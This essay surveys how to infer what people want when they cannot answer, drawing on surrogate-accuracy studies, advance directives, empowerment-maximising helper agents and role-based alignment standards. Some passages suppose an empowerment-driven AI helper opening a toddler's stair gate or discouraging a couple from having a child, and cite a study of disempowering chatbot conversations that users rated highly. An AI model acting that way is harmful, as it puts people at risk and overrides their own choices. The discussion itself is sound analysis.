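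Evidence beyond behaviour can help show what an animal wants. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares rewards inferred from the movements of freely exploring mice with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. It reports a correlation between the two, which suggests that the inferred rewards track something in the brain as well as the movements. The correlation doesn't show which outcome the mouse was seeking. Researchers could test that more directly by offering water and a nest when the model infers that the mouse is seeking water. If the mouse regularly chose the nest, that inference would be wrong, even if the model predicted the mouse's path well.

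## What can stand in for an answer

An infant can't say whether it wants a vaccination, and no choice test can offer it the disease as an alternative, but somebody still has to decide. A designer who can't rely on the respondent to answer any query, and has no independent way to check an inferred preference, has four main substitutes for an answer.

| Substitute | What it assumes | How it can go wrong |
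|---|---|---|
| Ask someone who knows the respondent | They can predict the respondent's wishes and set aside their own | They describe what they would want themselves |
| Use what the respondent said earlier | The wish has lasted and covers the present case | The respondent has changed, or never imagined this situation |
| Widen the respondent's options | More options help, whatever the respondent wants | Some options are dangerous or unwanted |
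| Follow a standard that fits the helper's role | People can agree on what good care is | The standard is mistaken or doesn't suit this individual |

### Asking someone else

When a patient can't make a decision, doctors in most US states turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is meant to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test surrogates' accuracy, researchers describe imaginary illnesses to patients who can still answer, ask which treatments they would want, and separately ask the surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin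 assigned by law, and in several studies physicians were less accurate than either.

A learner could treat a surrogate's prediction as a noisy answer. If it considers two options equally likely, a prediction that is right 68% of the time raises its belief in the predicted option from 50% to 68%. That provides about 0.1 bits of information on average, compared with 0.47 bits for the coffee robot's question about two paths 2 metres apart. Three relatives who agreed would raise the belief to 91% if their errors were independent, but members of one family may well share a wrong idea of a patient.

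Even a high score may not reflect any knowledge of the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered imaginary strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always said yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

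Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if the treatment offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and doesn't want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, which were easier than average. Some critics of such rules object that respecting patients means basing the decision on their own reasons, not just guessing correctly what they want. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends a newer proposal to base predictions partly on information about the individual, such as their past writing and decisions.

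One source of error is projection. *Research Advance Directives* cites a study in which 62.5% of surrogates gave judgments that reflected their own wishes rather than the patient's. Surrogates may also misjudge how much something matters. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 267 pairs in which surrogates generally knew which values were important to the patient, but significantly underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24. Across the studies it reviewed, surrogates' median accuracy was 71%.

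Researchers disagree about whether talking beforehand improves predictions. The 2006 review found that it didn't, while Clayton and colleagues list five studies in which discussion or planning was associated with better predictions. Some of those studies only compared families who had talked with families who hadn't, and families who talk about death may know each other better anyway.

If several people could answer, the learner also has to choose whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most reliable person isn't always the best choice. Suppose the learner already knows that apples are better than pears, but not whether the difference in reward is 0.2 or 2. A perfectly reliable teacher picks the apple every time, so the learner can't tell which difference is correct. A teacher with β = 1 picks the apple 55% of the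 time if the difference is 0.2 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so the learner can estimate the difference from how often this teacher makes mistakes.

Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers, with β ranging from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants. Their learner always asked the teacher whose answer should improve its estimate most. It began with the most reliable teachers, to find out which features people liked, and moved on to less reliable ones to find out how much people liked those features. This worked better than always asking the most reliable teacher.

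The method assumes that the learner knows every teacher's β and that all the teachers share one reward function. Surrogates break the second assumption whenever they project their own preferences onto the patient, because their answers follow their own reward function, however carefully they answer. To estimate how reliable a surrogate is, the learner would need some of the patient's own answers. It could ask a daughter to predict what her father would choose for lunch while he can still choose for himself, but accuracy about lunch might not carry over to decisions about ventilators.

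Nobody can calculate a figure like the 68% for infants, because infants can't supply the right answers. Shalowitz and colleagues point out a similar gap for adults. The studies compare surrogates' answers with what patients say while they are well enough to answer, and nobody can determine what patients want once they have lost that ability.

### Asking earlier

An adult who expects to lose the ability to decide can write down their wishes in advance. This avoids the surrogate's guesswork, but the person is answering a hypothetical query, often years before the situation arises.

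Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, argue that earlier reviews, which concluded that such wishes are stable, relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. They examined 25 newer studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview.

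Some of that increase would occur even if nobody changed their mind, because Murali and colleagues count anyone who gives a different answer at least once. If patients have a settled wish and report it correctly 80% of the time, 32% of them will appear to have changed their minds after two interviews, and 67% after five.

But slips don't explain every change, since some followed events in patients' lives. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to change their preference to dying at home. In another, patients who felt hopeless tended to shift their goal from living longer to living better. An advance statement may therefore reflect a person's mood at the time they wrote it.

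Broad wishes might last longer than specific ones, though Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between broad goals and specific preferences. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked frail older people for up to 24 weeks. Only 61% were consistent about whether extending life was important to them, but 86% were consistent about the importance of being comfortable. The consistency about comfort is of limited help, because nearly everyone wants to be comfortable, and a learner needs to know what a person would give up for it.

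The statement also has to reach whoever acts on it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in medical records matched patients' expressed wishes only 30.2% of the time.

A young child has made no earlier statement to consult, but may form an opinion later. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) consider whether a program could predict what a child will want as an adult. They discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, later changed her mind, and said at 18 that she was glad she had.

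Wilkinson and colleagues separate two questions that this case seems to answer together: what the future adult would choose if she could come back and decide now, and which decision she will be glad of later. The answers can differ because the decision may change her. Someone who has a treatment may build their identity around it and endorse it for that reason. If doctors had forced the transplant on Hannah, she might have stayed opposed to it. The evidence is also one-sided, because if Hannah had died after refusing, she could never have said whether she regretted it.

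Wilkinson and colleagues think this kind of prediction is probably inappropriate for children who will never be able to make such decisions. Nobody could check it, either by waiting for the child to grow up or by asking adults who were once in the same position.

### Helping without knowing what someone wants

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that machines could help by increasing a person's control over their surroundings instead of guessing their goals. Someone can help a stranger in the same way by holding a door open, without knowing where the stranger is going.

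In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained one program, the helper, to increase the choices available to another, the leader. In the simplest version, the helper's reward is the number of states the leader could reach within a set number of steps. Other versions also account for how likely the leader is to reach each state.

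In one test, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. A helper that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch, though nobody had told it that the leader wanted the apple. In a second test, the apple lay at the end of a blind corridor. Some short-sighted helpers blocked the entrance, which kept the leader out of a dead end where it would have had few places to go. Helpers that looked further ahead and gave more weight to the future stayed out of the way.

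The method also worked in harder games. In a game where two players had to cooperate to collect apples, the helper did about as well as a program that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than programs trained on that reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest the helpers did better because the leader's choices changed at every step, which gave them constant feedback, whereas the leader's reward changed mainly when it was caught.

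*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures how much difference a person's actions make to what happens later, which researchers call empowerment:

empowerment = H(future state) − average H(future state, given the person's action)

Empowerment has the same form as information gain. Suppose someone stands in a hall with two locked doors. They stay in the hall whatever they try, so their empowerment is 0 bits. If a robot unlocks both doors and the person uses each half the time, their choice of door determines which room they end up in, and their empowerment is 1 bit.

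The paper proves that high empowerment guarantees the person a certain level of reward, averaged over all the goals they might have. The proof assumes that the helper looks far enough ahead, that every state is reachable, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states. In a simulated kitchen with little room to move, each helper worked with a cook that was also a program. The team scored 91 points with the empowering helper, 39 with a helper that inferred the cook's reward, and 69 with one that moved at random.

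A later paper, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), tested a coding assistant with 18 people. The assistant was trained to fill in the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer would have a real decision to make. Participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78% of the time. But they were adults who knew what they wanted to write and could reject any suggestion.

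A toddler can't be relied on to reject a bad option. A stair gate keeps a toddler in one room, so a helper that tries to increase the number of places the toddler can reach would open it. The helper might close the gate again if it looked far enough ahead to predict that a fall would put the toddler in hospital, with fewer places to go. Its decision would depend on how far ahead the designer had set it to look. It would also have little reason to prevent a burn that hurt badly but healed within a week, because such a burn would barely reduce the toddler's options.

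Adults, too, may want fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. A machine trying to keep their options open might discourage them from having the child. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that the researchers flagged as potentially disempowering. These users may have wanted to hand over a decision, or may only have enjoyed the conversation at the time.

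The designer must also decide whose options count, since *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one person can take control away from bystanders. Supporters can reply that every objective has such problems. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) suggests that increasing human power across a group may be a safer aim for AI than maximising utility directly.

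### Standards that fit the role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that matching people's preferences is the wrong target for an AI system, even when those people are competent adults. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, change them, and hold different ones in different contexts, so it is unclear what matching them would mean. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

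Medicine already treats young children this way. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that doctors and parents base decisions for the youngest patients on the child's best interests, meaning whatever would best promote the child's welfare and health. Parents have an important say, but usually may not choose something likely to cause serious harm. With older children, adults also consider how well the child understands the decision, how serious it is, and whether it can be reversed.

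The child's wishes still matter under this standard. A treatment that would help in theory may not be worth giving if nurses would have to hold the child down every time. A robot looking after a toddler could keep the stair gate shut without estimating how much the toddler wants to go through it, but use a choice test to find out which snack the toddler likes.

A standard of this kind gives clear answers only where people agree about what is good for someone. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that often no treatment is medically best, and the right choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. Applying the best-interests standard then requires knowing what the patient would prefer, which is the question nobody could answer. Negotiation is also limited, because an infant or a dog can't take part and somebody has to speak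 for them.

### Whose judgement is it?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the view they reject "preferentist". A preferentist can reply that all these substitutes rely on someone else's judgement of what is good for the respondent, which asking is meant to avoid. A designer decides how far ahead the empowering helper looks, and a committee writes the standard. Even with an advance statement, someone has to decide whether it covers the present case.

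Evidence about surrogates supports this reply. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 5 of 26 experienced surrogates said they wouldn't use a program that predicted the patient's choice, because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Some of the 32% of predictions that surrogates get wrong may therefore come from people who were judging what was best for the patient instead of predicting what the patient would choose.

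Critics of preferentism can reply that queries also depend on outside judgement. The designer picks the options and the choice model, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of behaviour reveals a preference without further assumptions. But these assumptions concern how to interpret an answer. A standard of good care can overrule even a correctly interpreted answer, so the preferentist still has a reason to object to it.

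The two sides disagree most deeply about whether there is a fact about what the respondent prefers that better methods would find. If there is, the substitutes are temporary, and researchers should judge them by how often they get that fact right. Otherwise, no substitute can be accurate or inaccurate, and the remaining question is who should decide and by what standard.

In *Figuring out what Alice wants* and the discussion that follows it, Stuart Armstrong argues that human values don't exist in the world to be discovered, but that people's models of one another's values do. One commenter objects that these models can be wrong. If someone thinks you want X, but would conclude after long reflection that you want Y, a machine shouldn't act on X.

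When people imagine situations, they mentally label some outcomes as better than others. Armstrong proposes treating these labels as the raw material of preferences. Two people who behave identically could then want different things, and an observer who understood their brains could in principle detect the difference. The commenter doubts that neuroscience will make this possible within ten years, and points out that someone would still have to decide which mental processes count as a person's own wishes.

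On Armstrong's account, whether an answer exists may depend on the question as well as the respondent. An infant who screams in a cold bath is probably labelling the bath as bad, and a better method could confirm this. But the infant has never imagined a vaccination or the disease it prevents, so there may be no label to find and no right answer for a parent to predict.
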